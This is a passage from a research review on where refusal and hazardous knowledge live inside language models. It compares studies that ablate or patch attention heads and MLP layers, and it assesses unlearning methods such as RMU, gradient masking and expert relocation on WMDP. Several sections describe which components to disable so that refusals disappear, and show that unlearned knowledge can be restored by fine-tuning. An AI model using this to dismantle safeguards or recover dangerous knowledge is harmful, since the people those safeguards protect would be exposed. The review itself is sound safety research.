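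Si's method removed about 3% of the weights, thousands of times as many as Orgad's. In Mistral-7B, unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 23% to 46%. Si and colleagues did not block refusal in these tests, so they may have strengthened refusal more than they weakened harmful generation. Orgad and colleagues found no cleanly separable set of weights in a later version of Mistral-7B, which had no explicit safety training.

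### Late MLP layers and the next token

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, give the most direct argument for MLP layers. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones, patched a component's output from the harmless run into the harmful run, and measured its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}(M) = |P_{\text{hf}} - P_{\text{hl}}| - |P^*_{\text{hf}}(M) - P_{\text{hl}}|$$

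Here $P_{\text{hf}}$ and $P_{\text{hl}}$ are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and harmless requests, $P^*_{\text{hf}}(M)$ is the result of patching component $M$, and the bars denote the sum of the differences over all tokens. If the distance between the two runs is 1.2 and patching reduces it to 0.9, the indirect effect is 0.3.

In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, late MLP layers had positive effects, while most attention layers had effects near zero. The MLP effects ranged from about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B to 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation results mainly from failures in late MLP layers.

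Their measure looks only at the first token of the reply, so it can't support such a specific conclusion. If a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb but explains how to make a cake, a patch that brings the two runs closer may only have weakened refusal. That result would agree with the evidence that MLP layers write refusals, but it wouldn't show what makes a harmful answer possible. In a base model, the patch may only have changed the subject from bombs to cakes. In the one example they examine token by token, a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, patching certain late layers changed the model's most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither token begins a refusal or an answer.

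The layer-level results also conflict with the method Ganguli and Moraffah describe, which replaces all of a layer's hidden states with those from the harmless run. At the final layer, this should make the prediction identical to the harmless one and give the largest possible positive effect, yet they report a negative effect there in every model. They may have replaced something narrower than they describe. They also attribute harmful generation to a sparse set of neurons, but no small block of neurons had a significant effect by itself. That result would also be expected if the effect were spread over many neurons. A defense that steered the three layers with the largest effects improved results by only about 4%.

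The pruning results suggest that harmful generation depends more on earlier layers, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the harmful-generation weights from only the second half of that model left its score at 0.67, the same as without pruning, while removing them from the first half lowered it to 0.41. Late MLP layers could still have large effects when patched, because their outputs include what earlier layers contributed.

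## Why experiments disagree about where refusal sits

Disabling three attention heads removed most refusals in Llama-2-7b-chat. Yet when *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* disabled each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, the refusal rate never dropped. Experiments could disagree like this because researchers measured different kinds of effect or judged replies differently, because other components compensated for the ones removed, or because the models refuse in different ways.

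### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect on refusal is the amount its own output adds to the score of a refusal word. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later components. In the toy model with one head and one MLP layer, the head has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 3, while the MLP has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 3. The total effects add up to 6, but the model writes only 3 units of refusal, so total effects can't be used to divide refusal between attention and the MLP.

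Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a large gap between direct and total effects in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers are split into parts called experts. The model's attention layers contributed almost nothing to refusal directly. Kompella and Mahajan then estimated total effects by multiplying each component's output by the gradient of the refusal score. By this measure, the attention in layer 40 scored −10.2, as large in magnitude as the +10.2 of the experts in the last layer. Attention in this model seems to reduce refusal by changing the output of later layers, which a study of direct effects would miss. However, the gradient method is approximate because it extrapolates from the effect of very small changes.

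The same comparison is less informative for Sarvam-30B, the model they studied most closely. Its last attention layer had a direct effect of −2.0 and an estimated total effect of −8.9. But the corresponding figures for its last expert layer were +2.5 and +9.5, and these should nearly match because only the final rescaling follows that layer. The two methods must therefore use different scales, which could also account for most of the gap in attention.

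Studies that all measure direct contributions can still disagree if they stop at different depths. Siu and colleagues measured contributions to the refusal direction only up to the middle of the network and found the largest ones in attention. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured a similar signal through all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, comparing harmful words with neutral ones. MLP layers wrote 73% of the difference, nearly all of it from layer 18 onwards. Another 24% came from layers that use a substitute for attention that needs less compute, and 3% came from ordinary attention. This supports the idea that stopping halfway misses much of the MLP contribution, but Qwen3.5-4B has only eight ordinary attention layers, so it isn't a close match for the four models Siu's group tested.

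The distinction between direct and total effects explains how attention can matter to refusal even though MLP layers supply most of the preference for "Sorry". It can't explain why removing heads has a much larger effect in one study than in another, because removal measures total effects in both.

### Components that compensate

If a component helps the model both directly and through later components, removing it should reduce performance by at least as much as its direct effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that completed statements about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on another prompt. For most layers, performance fell by less than the direct effect.

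In the traced examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less once the earlier attention layer's support for that answer was gone. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier work had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

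Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. In some cases it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

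Perhaps 30% of this repair came from the rescaling before the final prediction, which keeps the vector's length roughly constant. Suppose the final vector is (6, 8), with a length of 10, and a larger first number raises the score for "Sorry". Rescaling the vector to a length of 1 makes that number 0.6. If one head supplied (2, 2), removing it leaves (4, 6), with a length of 7.2, and the rescaled number is 0.55. The head directly contributed 2/10, or 0.2, but removing it lowers the number by only 0.05. Repair from rescaling affects studies that measure scores more than studies that count refusals, because the rescaling multiplies every token's score by the same factor and so can't by itself change which token scores highest.

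Neither study looked at refusal, and the closest evidence on refusal is the dormant backup features that Prakash and colleagues found. But self-repair could plausibly explain two null results in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling a single head clearly changed the model's next-token scores, so the intervention was working, but it removed no refusals. Disabling all the attention in layer 12 didn't affect refusals either.

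The other null result comes from Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training. Disabling the first of its 40 attention layers lowered refusals from 16 out of 16 to 11, while disabling any other single attention layer made little difference. Disabling the first layer also made the replies more repetitive, so some of the drop may be due to general damage. A test with 16 requests would miss small effects, and the search didn't include disabling MLP layers. The results therefore show that no single attention layer after the first is indispensable, but several could still contribute jointly. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) similarly reports that zeroing up to 20 heads, ranked by their attention to the system prompt, removed at most one refusal in each of three models.

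Groups of heads can matter when single ones do not, as in Frank's tests on Phi-4-mini and in the toy model with two heads.

Layers may also offset each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer's output partly opposes that of the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The later layer also corrects less when the earlier layer's output is smaller, so removing a layer has less effect than its output suggests. This happened in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, but not in Phi, so it doesn't explain the null result in Phi-3-medium.

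The sharp contrast with Llama-2-7b-chat mostly disappears when we compare results from the same kind of removal. Zhou and colleagues got their large effects in that model by flattening heads' attention. Shrinking the output of heads they chose for a whole dataset had almost no effect, but shrinking the output of heads they chose separately for each request did weaken refusal, so some disagreement remains.

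### What counts as losing refusal

Researchers usually detect refusal by looking for stock phrases, comparing the scores of possible first words, or having a person or another model judge the reply. The table shows how these measures would typically classify different replies to a harmful request.

| Reply | Refusal phrases | First-word scores | Harmfulness judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Harmless |
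| Warning in unusual words, with no help | No refusal | No refusal | Harmless |
| Apology followed by usable instructions | Refusal | Refusal | Harmful |
| Gibberish | No refusal | Depends on the first word | Harmless |
| Usable instructions | No refusal | No refusal | Harmful |

The choice of measure may not matter much for ordinary replies. Kompella and Mahajan found that phrase matching and a language model's judgments agreed on 38 of 39 replies. Problems arise when an intervention makes the model write something unusual. For example, when Liu and colleagues disabled 50 neurons, most stock refusals became warnings that still gave no help.

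Incoherent text can distort the results even more. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), adding an increasingly strong vector to the residual stream of Mistral-7B first lowered attack success from 100% to 67.5%. At the highest strength, attack success returned to 100%, but only 2.5% of the replies were coherent. Judged by attack success alone, the strongest vector would seem to have had no effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling the first attention layer removed every refusal phrase, but the model wrote strings such as "silly silly noble glorious".

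The accuracy of phrase matching can vary between conditions even within one study. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* checked a sample of replies to a jailbreak and found harmful content in 45 of the 48 that contained no refusal phrase. But after an intervention that partly restored the model's harm signal, most of the further replies without a refusal phrase were harmless evasions. Phrase matching therefore made the intervention look less effective than it was.

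First-word scores have a different weakness, because a model may start refusing only after writing for a while. In Sarvam-30B, which reasons before it answers, Kompella and Mahajan added a harm direction to the residual stream at layer 10 during a single prediction. Refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the increase was gone by the output. When they added the direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. If they had tested only the single prediction, they would have concluded that the direction doesn't affect refusal.

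These problems make many effects look larger or smaller than they are, but they don't consistently favor one type of component. Zhou and colleagues attributed refusal to attention heads and Herring and colleagues attributed it to MLP neurons, though both used phrase matching. Zong and colleagues read every reply themselves and still found that MLP weights restored more refusals than attention weights. The choice of measure therefore can't explain why some studies favor attention and others MLP layers.

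### Different models and different training

The mixture-of-experts model Sarvam-30B has 128 experts in every layer after the first and selects six for each token. Kompella and Mahajan found that the experts in its last layer push the output toward refusal, while the attention in the same layer pushes against it. Halving that attention's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. Doubling the output of that layer's experts more than doubled perplexity and degraded the replies.

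Editing individual attention heads in the opposing layer changed almost nothing, but many of the model's replies in that test ended before it refused or complied. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, strengthening the experts raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points, to 59%, and strengthening them further garbled the text.

Experts are a form of MLP, so these results fit the view that MLP layers write refusal. Attention also opposes refusal outside mixture-of-experts models. Yin and colleagues found heads that suppress refusal in ordinary reasoning models, and in the aligned models that Weng and colleagues tested, attention's negative contribution to refusal was larger than its positive one.

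The type of safety training may also change which component looks most important. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways. The first method taught the model to imitate example replies, the second to imitate replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and the third, ORPO, to prefer good replies over bad ones. They used patching to find the five most important layers in each trained model, then tested the MLPs and leading heads in those layers. In the table, components that promote refusal have positive numbers and those that suppress it have negative numbers.

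| Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training (ORPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar for all components (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | Similar for all components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs, promoting refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

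The same test on the same Llama base model identified an attention head after one kind of training and MLP layers after the others. This is good evidence that refusal may not depend on the same components in all models, or even in all versions of one model. However, the head suppresses refusal. Nguyen and colleagues call the result consistent with earlier findings that safety depends on a few heads, but those heads supported refusal.

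The comparison also favors MLPs, because it matches a whole MLP layer against a single head, and in Llama-3.1-8B the layer has more than 100 times as many weights. The training methods differed in more than their objective. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, while the other two used 20,000. ORPO produced much safer models. On one set of attacks, the Llama model trained with it gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of requests, compared with 34.3% after plain imitation. The shift towards MLPs could therefore reflect how strongly a model learned to refuse.

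The Gemma results are the least certain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings of components had an average correlation of only 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after ORPO. In Qwen the correlations were at least 0.79, and MLPs dominated after every kind of training. Liu and colleagues also found refusal concentrated in late MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, so at least some of the difference between model families is probably real.

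### Comparing the main studies

| Study | Models | Intervention | Measure | Component credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b | Flattening or shrinking heads | Refusal phrases | A few heads |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2 chat, 7B and 13B | Pruning weights | Refusal phrases | Weights of both types, easier to separate in MLPs |
| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs, 7B and 8B | Copying weights | Replies read by hand | MLP weights |
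| Herring and colleagues | Eight Llama and Qwen models | Zeroing MLP neurons | Refusal phrases | MLP neurons |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Zeroing 50 MLP neurons | First-word scores, type of reply | Late MLP neurons, mainly in Qwen |
| Weng and colleagues | 18 pairs, with patching in a few | Patching attention, restoring MLP updates | First-word scores, refusals | Attention for recognition, MLPs for writing |
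| Siu and colleagues | Four models | Removing the refusal direction from chosen layers | Llama Guard 3 | Both |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three models | Blocking a steering vector's paths | Next-word scores, refusals | Both |
| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-medium | Zeroing heads and attention layers | Refusal phrases, coherence | No single head |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Two mixture-of-experts models | Scaling attention and expert layers | Refusal scores, judged replies | Experts for writing, attention against |
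| Nguyen and colleagues | Three models, each trained three ways | Patching heads and MLPs | Size of effect on refusal | Depends on training, often MLPs |

Zhou and colleagues searched only attention heads, and Herring's and Liu's groups searched only MLP neurons, so none of them could have found a role for the other component. Their positive findings are compatible. If heads supply a harm signal that neurons turn into refusal, disabling enough of either should weaken refusal.

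The disagreement about depth also looks smaller if we separate where training changed the weights from where the model writes refusal words. Weng's group found that late MLP layers wrote most of the refusal signal, while Zong and colleagues found a concentration in the middle. Zong and colleagues also copied attention and MLP weights into a recipient model from one half of the network at a time. In their Llama pair, the first half restored 18, 2 and 10 of 30 refusals on the three test sets, while the second half restored 0, 2 and 0. The recipient's own late layers may already have been able to write a refusal when earlier layers sent a strong enough signal. In the Qwen-based pair, the second half restored at least as many refusals as the first on every test set, so that explanation may not hold for every model.

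It is still unclear whether MLPs or attention matter more for their size. In Zong's Qwen-based pair, where the two can be compared at equal size, MLP weights did only slightly better than attention weights on most tests. The same comparison would be unfair to MLPs in the Llama pair, where four MLP layers have only about half as many weights as all the attention layers combined. The 50 neurons that Liu disabled in Qwen3-4B have fewer weights than a single attention head, but disabling them mostly changed how the model refused.

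These distinctions also don't settle whether safety training mainly changes attention or MLP weights. The results from Liu's, Zong's and Zhou's groups still conflict on this, but the three studies used different models and kinds of training, and none swapped both types of weights in both directions.

### An experiment that could settle the rest

A better test would apply every method to the same models. Nguyen and colleagues' models would be a good start, because they are public and include three kinds of safety training for each base model. Testing a mixture-of-experts model and a larger model as well would show whether the results hold for another architecture and at larger scale.

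Experiments should also intervene equally on attention and MLPs, for example by changing the same number of weights in each. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the attention layers together have as many weights as between seven and eight of the 32 MLP layers, and one head has as many as roughly 100 MLP neurons. Researchers could compare all the attention layers with many different sets of seven or eight MLP layers, and small groups of heads with groups of neurons that have the same total number of weights. A second fair comparison could match how much each intervention changes the residual stream.

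Researchers could test each group of components in three ways: setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average, and replacing it with the output from a matching harmless request. Flattening a head's attention should count as a separate test because it leaves a signal in place. After each removal, they should search again for backup components and disable those too. To find out what training changed, they could copy attention and MLP weights between the base and aligned models in both directions.

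One judge should read every complete reply and score how useful it would be for causing harm. A separate check should mark incoherent text so that it isn't counted as a refusal or a successful attack. Applying the same interventions to harmless requests would reveal general damage. Intervening on random groups of components, matched for size and layer, would show whether the choice of components mattered. Each condition would need a few hundred requests and repeated runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless requests changed between refusal and compliance.

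The competing views predict different results. If attention supplies the harm signal and MLPs write the refusal, restoring the original MLP outputs should bring refusal back when attention is disabled. Restoring later attention outputs should not bring it back when the MLPs are disabled. If refusal has no particular location, random groups of components should work nearly as well as selected ones. If the answer depends on training, the same test should point to different components in differently trained versions of the same base model, even with equal budgets.

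## Whether locating harmful knowledge helps to remove it

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, chosen knowledge. If harmful knowledge sits mainly in certain MLP layers, changing only those layers might remove more of it and do less damage elsewhere. A low score right after unlearning doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because the model may have lost only its usual way of retrieving it. Researchers therefore also test relearning, which is how quickly the knowledge returns with further training.

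For hazardous knowledge, most of them use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), whose questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Since guessing gives about 25%, only the part of a score above that reflects knowledge. If unlearning lowers accuracy from $W_0$ to $W$, the share of that knowledge it removes is

$$\frac{W_0 - W}{W_0 - 25}$$

A fall from 85% to 65% removes 20 of the 60 points above the 25% expected from guessing, or a third. A model that unlearning has broken also scores about 25%, so researchers also report scores on a general test such as MMLU.

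### What ordinary unlearning changes

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on a forget set, which contains the unwanted material, and a retain set of ordinary text. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, and gradient difference also keeps the loss on the retain set low. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which its developers published together with WMDP, changes the residual stream instead. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write its loss as

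$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(t)$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is its value before unlearning, and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the stream towards the same meaningless vector $c\,u$ on all hazardous text, and the second keeps it unchanged on ordinary text. Training can reduce this loss without erasing any facts from the model.

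To find out what fine-tuning methods change, Hong and colleagues made Llama-2-7b-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using gradient difference and DPO. Unlearning could alter the MLP neurons' value vectors, which hold the content, the coefficients that scale them, or what attention supplies. Hong and colleagues returned each of these to its original state in turn, five neighboring layers at a time, and compared the model's token scores with those of the original model:

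$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(\text{restored}, \text{original})}{\text{MSE}(\text{unlearned}, \text{original})}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of scores. If the MSE is 10 after unlearning and 4 after a restoration, the knowledge recovery score (KRS) is 0.6.

Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention outputs gave scores above 0.3 in the middle layers and above 0.4 in later ones. Restoring the coefficients of only the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and scores peaked above 0.9 when attention outputs and coefficients were restored together.

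The near-zero result doesn't by itself show that the value vectors were intact. If unlearning had wiped out both a neuron's coefficient and its value vector, restoring either one alone would recover nothing, because the neuron's output is their product. The score above 0.9 is better evidence because it shows that the unlearned model's own value vectors could still produce the original answers. But this evidence mainly concerns the late layers, where restoring the coefficients partly inserts the answer, because they came from the original model, whose earlier layers had already recalled the fact.

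Relearning experiments support the same conclusion without this problem. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that after WMDP material was unlearned with methods related to RMU, fine-tuning on a small number of relevant samples restored the lost knowledge in full. Biology samples also restored cybersecurity knowledge. Biology texts can't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must have stayed in the weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1,000 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. Some unlearning methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates.

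Hong and colleagues also found that as unlearning progressed, answers to unrelated questions got worse at roughly the same pace as answers about the target subject. Changing how a model retrieves its knowledge seems to affect much more than that subject.

### Aiming at the layers that look up facts

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that restricting edits to the right layers helps. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they replaced facts with false ones instead of deleting them. In their main test, they chose 16 or 64 athletes and trained each model to name the wrong sport for them, while preserving its knowledge of other athletes and its ability to predict ordinary text. They changed only the MLP layers where they had used probes to locate the lookup of an athlete's sport. For comparison, they changed components chosen by causal tracing, the same number of weights in random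 components, or the whole model.

All versions learned to give the false answer to the original question. On multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the false answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Editing random MLP layers or all MLP layers worked less well than editing the lookup layers, so leaving attention alone does not by itself explain the benefit.

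In the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so correct answers regained on the second half were recovered rather than learned from the new data. The models recovered up to 63% of the old knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

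That difference comes from a single task. In a second task, Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, but because the edit was the same for every player, retraining on half of them can restore the rest by simple generalization. In a third, with assorted facts about the world, none of the edited models relearned anything, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still recover the true sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers, which further supports editing those layers. But Guo and colleagues had used similar probes to choose them, so this check favors their method.

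### Changing the keys instead of the values

The best place to intervene within an MLP layer may not be where the harmful knowledge is stored. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared interventions on different matrices in three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters. In each trial, the researchers applied unlearning and then a fixed amount of relearning, and they rejected trials that damaged the model's performance on other text too much. They ran hundreds of trials for each option to find its best settings.

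The most effective target was the matrix that feeds the MLP's activation function. In an ordinary MLP, this is the first matrix, which contains the neurons' input patterns, or keys. In newer models with gated MLPs, it is the gate, an extra matrix that controls how active each neuron is. The second MLP matrix, which holds the value vectors, was a poor target because changing it disrupted other abilities too much. The query and key matrices of attention were also poor targets, but attention's value and output matrices showed some promise.

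Sondej and colleagues suggest that only the first matrix and the gate can switch a neuron off, and that a neuron in this state resists relearning. Training changes a neuron's value vector in proportion to the neuron's activation, so the vector doesn't change when the activation is zero. If the activation function is also flat at that point, the neuron's key doesn't change either, and the neuron stays off even when the information it stores would help predict the training text.

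If this explanation is right, the method durably blocks access to the knowledge but may leave it in the model. Its success would then support targeted unlearning, but not the idea of targeting the stored content. Someone might also still be able to recover the knowledge by changing the weights in another way, since Sondej and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

Attempts to delete the content directly were less successful. Sondej and colleagues searched their smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, for neurons that were active on Python code but not on other text, and removed them. Removing individual weights worked much better than removing whole neurons, but neither worked as well as unlearning by gradient descent. They also tried locating the relevant weights only once, before unlearning began. This worked well at first, but the location seemed to become outdated as the model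 changed.

### Located parts compared with random ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied this drift in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used patching to find the matrices most important for a task, then tracked them during fine-tuning. The important attention matrices changed a great deal, while the important MLP matrices changed much less. They then fine-tuned only the 800 matrices identified beforehand as most important, or only 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP. For arithmetic, both methods did better than training the whole model, but the important matrices did no better than the random ones, so the benefit seemed to come from training fewer weights.

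Unlearning WMDP biology gave a slightly different result. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology and on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test that the model was supposed to keep passing. Both tests have four options per question.

| Weights changed | WMDP biology | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Random matrices | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Located matrices | 26.4% | 45.7% |

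Located matrices did better than random ones on both tests, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the stability of MLP layers. They call the success of localization in such cases an illusion because it depends on the important parts happening to stay where they were. But the gap was only two points, and all three versions scored close to chance on WMDP, which left little room for a larger gap. The scores also measure forgetting, not resistance to relearning.

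Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, found similarly small gains. They scored attention heads and MLP neurons by their importance to the forget set and froze the least important 90%. On WMDP biology with Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy after unlearning from 33.7% to 32.4% with gradient difference and from 45.4% to 44.5% with NPO, but raised it from 26.8% to 27.3% with gradient ascent. No single layer stood out as crucial.

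Bao and colleagues tested relearning on invented facts about fictional authors. With NPO, only the targeted version withstood retraining. With DPO, the whole-model version held up from the start, while the targeted version declined at first and then recovered. This test did not include a comparison against random heads and neurons, so the gains could again come from changing fewer weights.

The strongest evidence against targeting comes from studies that test whether changing a model works better in the places where a method locates a fact. Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between a fact's measured location and how well editing there worked. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied toxicity, reached a similar conclusion about unlearning. These results could mean that location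 doesn't matter, or that the methods find the wrong location.

Boglioni and colleagues tried to separate the two by building models in which they knew which weights stored particular information. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details, such as phone numbers. They divided the invented people into six groups, assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights they had made available, and let the group's details change only those weights. They could then check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that stored a person's details.

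Even when current methods stopped the model from giving the details, they did poorly on this check, and the details were easy to bring back. When Boglioni and colleagues told a simple gradient-based method which weights to change, it removed the details thoroughly, and they were much harder to recover. So knowing exactly where knowledge is stored can help a great deal in removing it. But this knowledge was confined to particular weights by design, and ordinary pretraining may spread a fact over many more.

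### Choosing the location during training

A developer who controls pretraining can decide in advance where a model will store dangerous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method for this, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, then trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They labelled each article, and the training rules depended on its label.

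| Article | Reserved parts while the model reads | Weights that training may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | On | Reserved only |
| Confidently not biology | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The first rule keeps biology articles from changing the rest of the network. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parts. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero.

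The unlabelled articles matter because every classifier misses some of the text it should label. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the parts reserved for Spanish, though nothing in the training forced this. One model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After Shilov and colleagues deleted its reserved parts, it was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on just under a million tokens of it. In larger models, less Spanish leaked into the other parts, though the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

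In the relearning test on Wikipedia, each model was trained on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed. One comparison model had been trained on biology normally and then undergone RMU. Two others had been trained without the biology articles, and one of these also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| How the researchers limited biology | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
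| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related articles left out | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was therefore about as hard to reverse as leaving the articles out of training. Part of the delay in relearning could be due to general weakness, since the masked model was slightly worse at other subjects. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak model that had not been trained on the biology articles, the two relearned at the same rate in the later stages. Masking still did far better than RMU.

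The method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The experiment also differs greatly from removing dangerous knowledge from a current model. Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material would, and the models were too small for the WMDP benchmark to give meaningful results. The experiment also doesn't show where models normally store biology knowledge, because the reserved heads and neurons had no special role before training assigned them one.

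### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Jin and colleagues apply a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already finished pretraining. In each layer, their method, REX, first looks for the experts that process hazardous text more often than ordinary text:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}}$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the layer selects expert $i$ for each kind of text. An expert selected for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of ordinary ones scores 0.02. One selected for 12% and 2% scores 0.10, so it ranks higher even though the layer selects it less often.

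Jin and colleagues copy the top eight experts in each layer and weaken the originals, then train the model further. Hazardous text can change only the copies, while ordinary text runs without them and changes only the original experts. Extra loss terms steer hazardous text towards the copies. They then delete the copies and use a light form of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for three models with at least 26 billion parameters. The last three rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

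| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

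Deleting the new experts left 65% to 84% of the above-chance score, so most of the knowledge was still available elsewhere, either in the original experts or in parts that the relocation never changed, such as attention. Jin and colleagues instead emphasize that returning the new experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. This shows that the new experts were enough to restore nearly all the knowledge, but not that they were the only place it was stored.

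The choice of experts mattered in Intern-S2. Accuracy was 64.3% when Jin and colleagues deleted the new experts, but averaged 78.9% over five trials in which they deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts. General ability was the same in both cases.

The effect of deletion also survived fine-tuning better than the effect of RMU. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the cleaned models almost exactly to the scores they had after deletion alone, which removed nearly all of the effect of RMU. In Gemma 4, some of the effect of RMU lasted too. This is good evidence that removing weights can be more durable than adjusting them, even when the removal is far from complete.

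The lowest scores after fine-tuning, in the last row, depend on keeping the experts in place during training so that they absorb what the model learns about biology. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model gets it without the experts, so the row above better predicts the effect of their fine-tuning. Even that row may understate the risk, because Jin and colleagues left life-science material out of the fine-tuning data, and deliberate retraining on biology would probably restore more knowledge.

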